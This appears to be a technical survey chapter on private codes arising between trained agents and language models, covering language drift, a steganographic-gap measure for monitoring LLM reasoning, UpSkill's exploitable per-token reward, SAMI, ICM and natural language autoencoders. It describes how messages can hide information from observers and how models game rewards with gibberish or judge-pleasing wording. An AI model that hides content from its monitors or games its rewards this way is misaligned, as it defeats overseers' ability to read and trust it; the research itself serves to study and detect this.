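Agents that start with a human language can also develop private codes. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one network to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then trained the two together to translate French image captions into German, with English as the message between them. The first network's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. Increasing this reward raises a lower bound on the information that the message carries about the German sentence, but the reward does not require the message to be in English.

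The researchers measured both translations with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one. They also tried adding two terms to the reward. The first, the log probability of the message under a language model trained on Wikipedia, favoured fluent English. The second, called visual grounding, scored how well a separate network could match the message to the photograph the caption described.

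| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the networks were trained on the task reward alone, the English became repetitive and some words changed meaning. In one run, the first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences that should have contained "child", and the second network correctly translated "punk" as the German word for "child". The training data never used "punk" in that sense.

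The language model restored much of the grammar, but fluent messages could still leave out content, such as the colour of a man's jacket, which grounding helped keep. Both terms also improved the German, so the private code wasn't even a good solution to the task in this experiment. Under the task reward alone, most of the improvement in German came from the second network's learning. Letting the first network change its English added only about 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly 15.

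Continued language training was less successful in a referential game with cartoon scenes. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, 2020) started with a network that writes captions and rewarded it when a listener picked the right one of two similar scenes. They then replaced the listener with people.

| Speaker | Success with its trained listener | Success with people |
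|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Fixed caption writer, reward for choosing among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

Continued caption training and the KL penalty both limited the damage, but people still did worse with these speakers than with one that had received no reward. The fixed caption writer worked best because the reward could influence only which caption the speaker chose.

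A private code is possible even when every message is fluent and true. In another test, the speaker chose among five captions that people had written for the target scene. That choice can convey up to 2.32 bits, and picking between two scenes takes only 1. When the networks that process the images were also trained on the reward, the trained listener picked the right scene 96% of the time and people 88%. Without that training, people did better than the listener, at 92% against 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the trained listener still picked the right one.

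*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts with a model trained on human data, then repeatedly alternates between training for the task and training by imitation. This approach preserved grammar and solved the task better than standard methods.

The same question now arises for language models that reason in writing before answering and are rewarded only for correct answers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define drift as the average KL divergence from the distribution of human text to that of the model. They prove that drift can grow without limit under this kind of reward, while supervised training on a fixed set of examples keeps it bounded.

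Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't mean that good reasoning has to become unreadable, because a model can drift simply by being right more often than people are. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but is right 99% of the time. The model has drifted by 0.14 nats. If it errs only once in a million, the drift is 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a change in how reasoning leads to answers is drift too.

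Their experiments used three small models and school mathematics problems. Other models received part of the written reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from worked examples, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so the researchers suggest that reasoning drifts when a model learns something new. Models from separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also had trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each had developed its own conventions.

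### Information relative to a reader

Mutual information can't register any of this, because it doesn't depend on who reads the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that does. First choose a class V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers or everything a person could work out by looking. The usable information that X provides about Y is

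I_V(X→Y) = min over q in V of E[−log q(y)] − min over q in V of E[−log q(y|x)]

The first term is the lowest average surprisal that any decoder in V can achieve when predicting Y without X. The second is the lowest that any decoder in V can achieve when given X. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference is ordinary mutual information.

An intercepted encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, but its usable information is close to zero for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message increases its usable information, just as the invertible networks of Tschannen and colleagues increased the information usable by a linear classifier.

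Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues show that samples give a reliable estimate if the class of decoders is simple enough. For linear decoders that predict with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information is proportional to the fraction of variance explained.

The cartoon game is a rough example. The speaker that never learned English succeeded with its own listener 98% of the time, so its messages gave that listener about 0.86 bits of information about which scene was the target. With people as listeners, it succeeded 50% of the time, so its messages gave them about zero bits.

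### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this kind of difference into a measure of hidden information. Older definitions compare a suspicious message with ordinary ones, but nobody has a collection of a language model's reasoning that is known to hide nothing. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much a message Z helps two readers with some task Y:

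steganographic gap = I_receiver(Z→Y) − I_observer(Z→Y)

The receiver is the intended reader, and the observer should have similar abilities but not know the code. Any score that suits the task can measure "help." Log probability gives a gap in bits, and accuracy gives a gap in percentage points.

Suppose a program either brightens every pixel of an image very slightly or leaves the image unchanged, with equal probability. A trained receiver that can always detect the change gains 1 bit of information about what the program did. A person who can't see the difference gains none and guesses correctly half the time, so the receiver's advantage is 1 bit, or 50 percentage points of accuracy.

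The result changes with the observer and the task, although the image stays the same:

| Observer | Task | Receiver gains (bits) | Observer gains (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person looking at the image | Recover the hidden bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person with a crude filter, right 75% of the time | Recover the hidden bit | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Software that detects the brightness change | Recover the hidden bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
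| Person looking at the image | Say whether it shows a cat or a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A gap of zero therefore rules out hidden information in a message only for one task and one kind of observer. Anwar and colleagues showed this using written reasoning in which they had disguised the words but not the numerals. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve a mathematics problem, because the numerals were enough to find the answer. It rose sharply when the task was to notice a particular kind of remark. In another experiment, the gap shrank when the observer had more time to reason about the text.

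The gap can also be negative. Anwar and colleagues tested summaries of loan applications whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality. Both readers predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy after reading the summary, but the observer started from a lower score and so gained more. The measure correctly shows no private code here, since anyone can read the tone, but it doesn't detect that the summaries are biased.

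A positive gap can also be misleading. The receiver may gain more than the observer from an entirely open message because it is better at the task, or because the message is in French and only the receiver knows French.

### Incidental codes and concealment

Two systems can have the same steganographic gap for different reasons. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had no observer to hide from, and their reward would have been just as high if people could read every symbol. Their code was private only because nothing penalized privacy. Concealment requires a reason to avoid being understood, such as an instruction to keep a message secret or a penalty for what an observer can read. Researchers have produced hidden encodings in language models under training pressure.

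Asking models to be brief can unintentionally produce a private code. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that handle both images and text play a referential game with ten images. When GPT-4o could use only one word, it invented words, such as "Varok" and "Zylo", for 64% of its descriptions of simple geometric scenes. The researchers then asked it to devise a concise language. On pictures of flags, descriptions of about ten characters in this language led to the right image 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of that length. A receiver that did not know about the new language did worse by 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on geometric scenes. The researchers had not asked GPT-4o to hide its meaning from an observer here, though they did ask models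 to do so in a separate condition.

A message's appearance is a poor guide to which kind of code it contains. Anwar and colleagues point out that strange wording can be a harmless side effect of training, while text with hidden content can look normal. Paraphrasing, which researchers also use to test model-written descriptions of activations, can miss a code that survives rewording or remove legitimate content along with the code. A better test is to change the setup so that nothing in training or the instructions depends on what an observer can read. If a private code still appears, it is incidental.

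The remedy depends on whether training rewards secrecy. If nothing favours privacy, a modest reward for ordinary meaning can be enough to prevent a private code, as visual grounding and the language model did for Lee and colleagues. If training does reward secrecy, the reward for ordinary meaning has to outweigh it, and the agents may learn a new code that evades whichever observer the designers use. CycleGAN's hidden signals are an intermediate case, because nobody intended concealment but the discriminator penalized obvious signals.

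## Language models rewarded for distinguishable answers

The speaker and listener in a referential game are separate networks, but one language model can fill both roles. In UpSkill, a method by Shah and colleagues, the prompt names one of five numbered strategies and the model writes an answer. The method uses the same model's probabilities to measure how clearly the answer reveals the number. The model receives one reward for revealing the number and another for being correct. Shah and colleagues wanted five attempts at a mathematics problem to take five different approaches, but the attempts often differed only in format, language or coherence.

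### Why five attempts should differ

UpSkill aims to improve pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure suits tasks where a program can check the answers, such as writing code that has to pass tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Qwen 2.5-7B, one of the models in the study, gets 53.4% of attempts right on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. If every problem were equally hard for it, its pass@5 would be 97.8%. The actual figure is 86.0%, because the model fails some problems nearly every time.

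Training on correctness alone can make repeated attempts less useful. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and "yes" is more likely to be right. The model gets the most reward on average by always answering "yes", but then repeated attempts all give the same answer.

UpSkill adapts CSF, the robot skill method of Zheng and colleagues, to text. The program draws a strategy number z from 1 to 5 and puts "Strategy z" in front of the question x. The model writes several answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. An answer's information reward is a sum over its tokens:

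r = Σ log [p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / average over z′ of p(yₜ | x, z′, earlier tokens)]

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and the average runs over all five strategies. A token's reward is zero if it is equally likely under every strategy, and ln 5, or 1.61 nats, if only the current strategy would produce it. The total reward is the correctness reward plus α times the information reward, minus β times a KL penalty. At test time, the model makes one attempt with each strategy number.

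### Arithmetic puzzles

In the first test, a very small model received three single digits and had to combine two of them with an operator to get the third. Given 2, 3 and 6, for example, it could write 2 × 3. Before reinforcement learning, its pass@1 was 0.313 and its pass@5 was 0.665.

Training on correctness alone raised both pass@1 and pass@5 to 0.793. The model had become almost deterministic, so five attempts were no better than one. With the information reward, pass@5 reached 0.897, but pass@1 was only 0.390. The strategies had specialised in different operators, and one attempted only division and remainders. Each strategy therefore failed on most puzzles, but together they solved more. The method worked as its designers intended on this task, partly because an answer has only three tokens, which leaves almost no room to change the wording without changing the calculation.

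However, neither of these runs had a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained an equally capable model on correctness with a KL penalty but no information reward. Its pass@5 was between 0.927 and 0.944, and its pass@1 was above 0.9. Adding the information reward to these runs lowered pass@5 at every weight they tried. The reward helped only when the starting model was weaker, by about 3 points on average with the best weight. The increase from 0.793 to 0.897 is therefore measured against a run whose answers had lost their variety, and a KL penalty prevented that loss better than the information reward did.

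### Grade-school word problems

Shah and colleagues then trained three larger models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on 500 others. The models were Qwen, Llama 3.1-8B, and R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. The table gives pass@1 and pass@5 for the run with the best pass@5 in each category.

| Training | Qwen | Llama | R1-Distilled |
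|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% / 86.0% | 77.0% / 90.4% | 31.2% / 70.4% |
| Correctness | 58.5% / 89.8% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 36.2% / 75.6% |
| Correctness and information | 64.7% / 93.0% | 78.0% / 94.0% | 20.4% / 60.6% |
| Information only | 61.6% / 91.2% | 75.2% / 91.2% | 21.8% / 62.0% |
| Information and KL penalty | 55.0% / 90.0% | 77.6% / 92.8% | 30.2% / 71.2% |

Adding the information reward to the correctness reward raised Qwen's pass@5 by 3.2 points and its pass@1 by 6.2. Llama's pass@5 gain amounted to only four of the 500 problems, and its pass@1 was 6.2 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. R1-Distilled got worse on both measures, and its pass@5 ended 9.8 points below its level before training.

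The most surprising result is that Qwen's pass@5 rose from 86.0% to 91.2% with information alone, although training never used a correct answer. But this run later collapsed, and the figure comes from the last checkpoint saved before then, at step 800 of 2,000. Llama's checkpoint comes from step 200. The method therefore still required someone to notice when to stop training.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Shah and colleagues left out runs that collapsed or whose information reward did not rise. They also gave the untrained and correctness-only models the bare question each time, so some of UpSkill's extra variety may come from its five different prompts. The benefit did not carry over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen's best pass@5 was 82.9% with or without the information reward, while Llama's fell from 72.6% before training to 68.3% after.

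### Spanish, Chinese and gibberish

Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase instead of distinct ways of solving a problem. Their main example shows this. The problem asks how much more laundry Raymond does than David, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, twice as much as Raymond and four times as much as David. Under strategy 1, the model divides 400 by 4 and by 2, then subtracts. Under strategy 3, it introduces the letters D and R and writes 4D = 400, then does the same divisions and subtraction.

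In one Llama model, the five strategies had recognisable styles:

| Strategy | Typical answers | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chaotic and self-referential | 54.6% |
| 2 | Clean, step by step | 75.2% |
| 3 | Narrative, starting by repeating the problem | 79.2% |
| 4 | Very long explanations | 76.4% |
| 5 | Similar to strategy 2 | 72.2% |

A Qwen model distinguished some of its strategies by answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. These encodings are trivial because a reader can easily tell the answers apart, but the mathematics may be identical. Shah and colleagues say they did not aim for strategies people could interpret, and that prompting is a better way to get those. But a change of language improves pass@5 only if it leads the model to make different mistakes.

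In the worst cases the answers stopped making sense. Shah and colleagues report that runs often collapsed when the model maximized the information reward by producing a different kind of "gibberish" for each strategy. This works because five kinds of nonsense are as distinguishable as five kinds of proof, and they are probably easier to learn. R1-Distilled often repeated a word or phrase endlessly.

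The training logs show how little the information reward reveals about the quality of the answers. This table gives averages over the last 100 training steps, with pass@5 for the runs that the researchers went on to test:

| Model | Weight α | Learning rate | Information reward | Accuracy in training | pass@5 in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.43 | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen | 1 | 0.00003 | 8.05 | 95.4% | 91.2% |
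| Qwen | 5 | 0.00001 | −4.26 | 16.9% | – |
| Qwen | 5 | 0.00003 | 8.05 | 95.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.08 | 68.7% | – |
| Llama | 1 | 0.00003 | −0.57 | 74.7% | 94.0% |
| Llama | 5 | 0.00001 | 6.33 | 67.3% | – |
| Llama | 5 | 0.00003 | 6.35 | 1.0% | – |

The last two Llama runs earned almost the same information reward, 6.33 and 6.35, but one got 67.3% of its answers right and the other 1.0%. For both models, the run with the best pass@5 ended with an information reward that was close to zero or negative. Still, when Shah and colleagues tested saved versions from two runs, more than 60% of the improvement in pass@5 came during the short period when the information reward shot up. Beyond some point, a higher information reward did not bring a higher pass@5.

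### Earning the same reward at every token

The published formula also isn't capped at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is the most information an answer can carry about which of the five strategies the prompt named. Shah and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

Consider the whole answer τ first. Its information about the strategy is

log p(τ | x, z) − log [average over z′ of p(τ | x, z′)]

The average includes the current strategy with a weight of one-fifth, so it is at least one-fifth of p(τ | x, z), and the difference between their logarithms is at most ln 5. To split this difference correctly among tokens, the weights must change as the answer proceeds. Once the first few words have shown that the strategy is number 3, number 3 should have nearly all the weight in the average. Later tokens then receive almost no reward, because they reveal nothing new about the strategy. UpSkill's formula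 instead keeps every weight at one-fifth throughout the answer.

Suppose each of the five strategies repeats its own word, regardless of the preceding text. The first word reveals the strategy and receives a reward of 1.61 nats. The second word reveals nothing more, but it receives another 1.61 nats because it is still impossible under the other four strategies. An answer of 100 such words receives 161 nats, while a correct answer normally receives about 1 nat.

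Ordinary paraphrase can exploit the same flaw. Suppose a sentence offers five equivalent wordings, and each strategy uses its favourite 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Every wording then has an average probability of 20%, and the expected reward is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.15/0.2) = 0.105 nats

Over 100 such choices, the model earns 10.5 nats, more than six times the true maximum, for a slight preference among synonyms.

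A real choice of method may earn much less reward. If an answer opens by setting up an equation, the model would probably go on to solve it whichever strategy number the prompt contained. The later tokens are then about equally likely under all five strategies and earn no reward. The formula therefore rewards habits that recur throughout an answer more than a single decision at the start, which may partly explain why formatting and gibberish did so well.

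Shah and colleagues describe the average of this reward as an estimate of the mutual information. In expectation, it is never below the true value, because averaging with the wrong weights can only lower the expected log probability in the denominator. Raising Barber and Agakov's lower bound guarantees a higher minimum for the mutual information, but raising an overestimate gives no such guarantee. Updating the weights would take little extra computation, since the program already computes the probability of every token under every strategy and could use these probabilities for the update.

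Two Qwen runs with different weights both logged a value of 8.05, which equals 5 × ln 5. A sum over five answers would give exactly this if each had reached the true limit of ln 5, so the value is probably not proof that the models exploited this flaw. *Parallel Scaling with Entropic Reasoners*, an earlier project report by Shah, Yang and Yang, defined the reward as a sum over several answers and used the probability of each whole answer instead of separate tokens. The code behind the published runs may have kept this definition or capped the reward. Neither explains the average of −4.26, because true mutual information cannot be negative.

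Correcting the weights would not remove the basic shortcut. A model with five modes of gibberish would still earn the full 1.61 nats, but only once instead of at every token.

### Correctness, the KL penalty and embeddings

The correctness reward is the most direct protection against gibberish, but a large enough information reward can outweigh it. When a model gets far more reward from information than from correctness, as in the Llama run with 1.0% accuracy, its total reward may rise even if it loses nearly every correct answer. Once all the answers in a group are wrong, the correctness reward also no longer distinguishes between them, which may be why Shah and colleagues found these collapses hard to reverse.

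R1-Distilled, the most fragile model, did better with a KL penalty. Its pass@5 fell 8.4 points below its untrained level when mutual information was the only reward, but rose 0.8 points above that level with the penalty, although the learning rate was also much lower. Llama improved too, while Qwen gained slightly less than without the penalty.

UpSkill's penalty compares the original model with the average of the five strategies, so strategies can differ from each other as long as their average stays close to the original. The penalty rules out gibberish, which the original model rarely writes, but it still allows arbitrary ways of sorting normal answers, such as by the last digit of their word count. InfoGAN's realism loss similarly allows codes based on pixel counts.

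Shah and colleagues also tried to reward differences in meaning. They used a fixed text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then estimated the mutual information between vector and strategy from the distances between neighbouring vectors. Because the embedding model is fixed, it cannot learn a private code with the language model. But the estimate needed 30 answers to each question, six for each strategy, and produced only one number for all 30. When Shah and colleagues used this reward without the token reward, it stayed near zero throughout training.

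Qwen did far worse with both rewards than with the token reward alone. On 100 test problems, weighting the two equally cut its pass@5 from 87% to 33% and its pass@1 from 73% to 3%. Several strategies produced incoherent text or repeated the same words, despite a KL penalty. The three researchers suspect that Qwen had run out of sensible ways to make its answers differ. In *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information*, the workshop version of UpSkill, Shah, Yang and colleagues also call the estimator unstable. Even a stable estimator would ignore how far apart the vectors are, so answers in Spanish and Chinese could still score well.

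*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) splits an existing model into a router, which picks a strategy for each question, and a generator, which answers using that strategy. With ordinary variational training, the generator can fail in the opposite way by ignoring the strategy, the same posterior collapse that affects powerful image generators. The paper's objective measures how much the strategy reduces the original model's loss, as a fraction of that loss, and concentrates on tokens that the original model predicted poorly. This keeps the learned codes from encoding the predictable tokens that make up most of a worked solution. On algorithmic tasks with several known solutions, the codes matched the known strategies. The objective may not separate method from style in ordinary prose, where the choice of a synonym can be as hard to predict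 as the choice of a method.

### Whether different text means different chances of success

Shah and colleagues support UpSkill with a proof that more mutual information guarantees a better pass@k. The proof rests on two assumptions, the first of which is that the five strategies, averaged together, give the same distribution of answers as the original model. So if the original model's success rate on a question is a and strategy z's is a_z, the five values of a_z must average to a.

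Under this assumption, variety in success rates always raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, if the average rate stays the same. For example, if two strategies each succeed half the time, trying both gives at least one success with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, the average is still 50%, but the probability rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%.

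The second assumption connects success rates to text:

|a_z − a| ≥ η × δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the strategy's answers and the original model's, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The number η has to be above zero. In words, a strategy that writes different text must also have a different chance of being right. The proof then shows that, of the cases in which all k of the original model's attempts would fail, the strategies rescue at least the fraction

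1 − exp(−k η² I² / 2φ(k)²), with φ(k) = k ln k / (k − 1)

For five strategies that the text reveals perfectly, I is ln 5 and the exponent is −1.6η². The guaranteed improvement is 1.6% of the remaining failures if η is 0.1, and there is no guarantee if η is zero.

Shah and colleagues justify the second assumption by supposing that strategies differ in meaning as well as in style, but the training was supposed to produce that difference. A strategy that translates the original model's answers into Spanish has a δ close to 1 and the same success rate, so η must be close to zero. Sorting answers by word count also satisfies the first assumption but violates the second, unless length happens to predict correctness. Because the second assumption excludes trivial encodings, the proof cannot show that the reward avoids them.

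The first assumption also matters because it means that a strategy can be worse than average only if another is better. In practice, training can simply add a bad strategy, as it did with Llama's chaotic one. R1-Distilled's average success rate fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, so its strategies no longer averaged to the original model.

The proof also gives an upper limit on the improvement, which approaches zero as the mutual information does. This limit does not need the second assumption, because success rates can differ only if the answers do. Information about the strategy is therefore necessary for the kind of improvement the proof describes, but not sufficient. The workshop version claimed only the upper limit.

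### Answers that reveal written principles

UpSkill's strategy numbers mean nothing to the model before training. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, used written instructions as the code instead. Their method, SAMI, works as follows:

1. A language model writes principles, such as being concise, along with their opposites.
2. The program combines these into short lists, called constitutions, and draws two for each question.
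3. The model being trained writes one answer under each constitution.
4. Training adjusts the model so that each answer is more probable under its own constitution than under the other, and each constitution favours its own answer over the other one.

For an answer y written under constitution c, the first of these comparisons is

log [p(y | x, c) / average over both constitutions of p(y | x, c′)]

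Because this uses the probability of the whole answer, it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the answer is. SAMI therefore doesn't share the flaw in UpSkill's published formula. (Fränken and colleagues report bounds of 1.27 and 1.91 for the untrained model on two sets of questions, which must be on a different scale from the two-constitution training objective.)

SAMI was used to train Mistral-7B, a base model without instruction training, on requests from a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers followed the constitution better. After three rounds of training, the SAMI model's answers beat the base model's in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on potentially harmful ones, after a correction for length. Against the developers' instruction-trained version of Mistral, it won 54% and 57% of comparisons, respectively. Llama 3-70B also learned from more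 varied principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate. When it could reason before summarising, it won 68% of comparisons on principles from training and 67% on new ones.

The objective rewards a model for answers that reveal which constitution it received, whether or not they follow it. A model that always did the opposite of what its constitution said, such as giving harmful answers when told to be harmless, would score just as well. SAMI avoids this because a pretrained model already tends slightly towards the right interpretation, and training amplifies that tendency. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least a weak tendency of this kind at the start.

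Some of the published answers suggest a smaller shortcut: repeating the constitution's words, which makes the constitution easier to identify without improving the answer. Under a constitution that called for "detailed and insightful" responses, the trained model introduced its pumpkin pie recipe as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe was much the same as the untrained model's. In another case, a user wanted pranks with a pen, and the model responded that it could not suggest illegal ones "as per the constitution", which the user had never seen. This repetition may have raised the win rates, since GPT-4 was also given the constitution when it judged the answers.

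SAMI can also produce gibberish if training continues for too long. The main safeguard was to train very little. The three rounds for Mistral used two, four and six gradient steps, and each round started again from the original model. These limits keep the model close to its original behaviour, where the words of a constitution still have their usual meaning. A KL penalty did not help in early tests. Training also made the dialogue answers longer, but it did not lengthen summaries when the principles asked for brevity.

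*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compares SAMI with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A GPT-4 judge assessing how well answers followed principles preferred SAMI's 57.5% of the time. The project first had Llama-3.1-8B generate its own training data, as SAMI normally does, but switched to data from the instruction-trained version, so the result is weaker evidence that a base model can improve from its own answers alone.

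### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a related objective to label data without human help. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each of many claims a label of True or False. It scores a set of labels by how well a pretrained model can predict each one from the claim and all the other labelled examples:

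P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Labels that follow a single concept, such as mathematical correctness, should score well because the examples make the concept clear. But labelling every claim True scores even better. After a few hundred examples labelled True, the model can predict the next label with near certainty, so P approaches its maximum of zero.

These labels carry no information about the claims, because a label that never varies has zero entropy, which limits the mutual information to zero. The variational bound, H(Y) + E[log q(y|x)], shows where the two objectives differ. ICM's score corresponds to the second term alone:

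| Labels | Entropy H(Y) | Average log probability | Bound on mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All True, predicted with certainty | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half True and half False, each predicted with 90% probability | 1 bit | −0.15 bits | 0.85 bits |

Predictability alone favours the first row, and mutual information favours the second. UpSkill can leave out the entropy term because the program draws the strategy numbers, so the model cannot change how often each one comes up. ICM chooses the labels itself, so it can make prediction easier by removing variation in the labels.

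Wen and colleagues prevent this with logical consistency rules. In Alpaca, a dataset that compares pairs of answers, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must receive different labels. Half of these claims must then be labeled False, which restores a full bit of entropy. Without the rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rarely happened even without a rule.

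The rule for TruthfulQA and GSM8K is weaker. It only prohibits labelling two different answers to the same question True, so labelling every answer False satisfies it and maximizes predictability. The search probably avoids this solution because it starts from eight randomly labelled examples, then adds or revises one label at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. A more thorough search for the highest score might produce worse labels.

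Llama models trained on ICM's labels nevertheless came close to models trained on the correct labels, with 77.0% accuracy against 78.1% on judging GSM8K solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, and training on human annotators' labels gave 65.5%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

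Maximizing mutual information would rule out the constant labels but leave many other useless ones. Labelling the longer half of the claims True would score a full bit, and so would swapping True and False throughout a correct set. ICM has an advantage because its score comes from a pretrained model that already associates "True" with true claims. Relying on that model also limits what ICM can learn. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems where the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This simple rule would have made every label predictable, but the pretrained model did not connect the sun with good poetry, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

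## Text descriptions trained to reconstruct a model's activations

Like ICM, methods that train language models to describe what happens inside other language models rely on word meanings learned in pretraining.

When a language model reads a text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answer, such as a plan for the next rhyme in a poem. Researchers would like to read this information in plain English, but nobody has a dataset of activations paired with correct descriptions to train a model to translate them.

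*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which a model called the verbalizer writes a description of an activation and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. CycleGAN uses the same loop, with a map in place of the few paragraphs of English, so the description could likewise contain information that only the reconstructor can use.

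### How an NLA learns

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, whose activations it will describe. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's layers up to the one that supplies the activations, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The main stage of training repeats these steps:

1. Run the target model on some text, take the activation h at one token, and rescale it to length 1.
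2. Insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where the vector for a word would normally go, and sample several descriptions z.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which produces a guess, AR(z).
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to smaller errors, and ordinary regression to make the reconstructor more accurate.

Both models therefore work to reduce the same loss:

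L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. At 0.75, a quarter of the error from guessing the average remains. As in other autoencoders, reducing the squared error raises a lower bound on mutual information, here between the activation and its description.

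Training from plain copies of the target model was unstable, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries of the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8, with progress roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

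A KL penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start:

maximize E[−‖h − AR(z)‖²] − β × KL(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with β set to 0.01.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher independently developed nearly the same method. That version, also for Qwen3-8B, was first trained to answer questions about activations and predict nearby words. Its descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 about 96% of the time, but they often changed the details. For example, the description of a word problem about Alice giving away apples had Sarah giving away marbles.

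### Room for a code

The training objective only requires that a description help the reconstructor recover the activation. The paper on NLAs states that "nothing in this objective constrains" the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

A description could hold a very large code. Open-model NLAs typically write up to 150 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a 150-token description can carry roughly 2,580 bits. Even two arbitrary tokens have 22.5 billion combinations, enough to give every activation in a large training set its own label.

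Fluent English leaves less room for a hidden code, but still plenty. If a description contains 50 places where either of two phrasings would sound natural, the choices can carry 50 bits, enough to distinguish about 10¹⁵ activations. The KL penalty discourages such a code more than UpSkill's did, because it applies to each activation separately, not just to an average. If the warm-started verbalizer would choose either phrasing half the time, always choosing one of them for a given activation adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. But the penalty preserves the style of the summaries and doesn't measure whether they are correct, so a true new detail also adds to the divergence if the warm-started verbalizer would rarely have included it.

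Codes can develop without a warm start. In some early runs without one, the text became garbled while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to hidden encodings even with a warm start, though they have not observed this.

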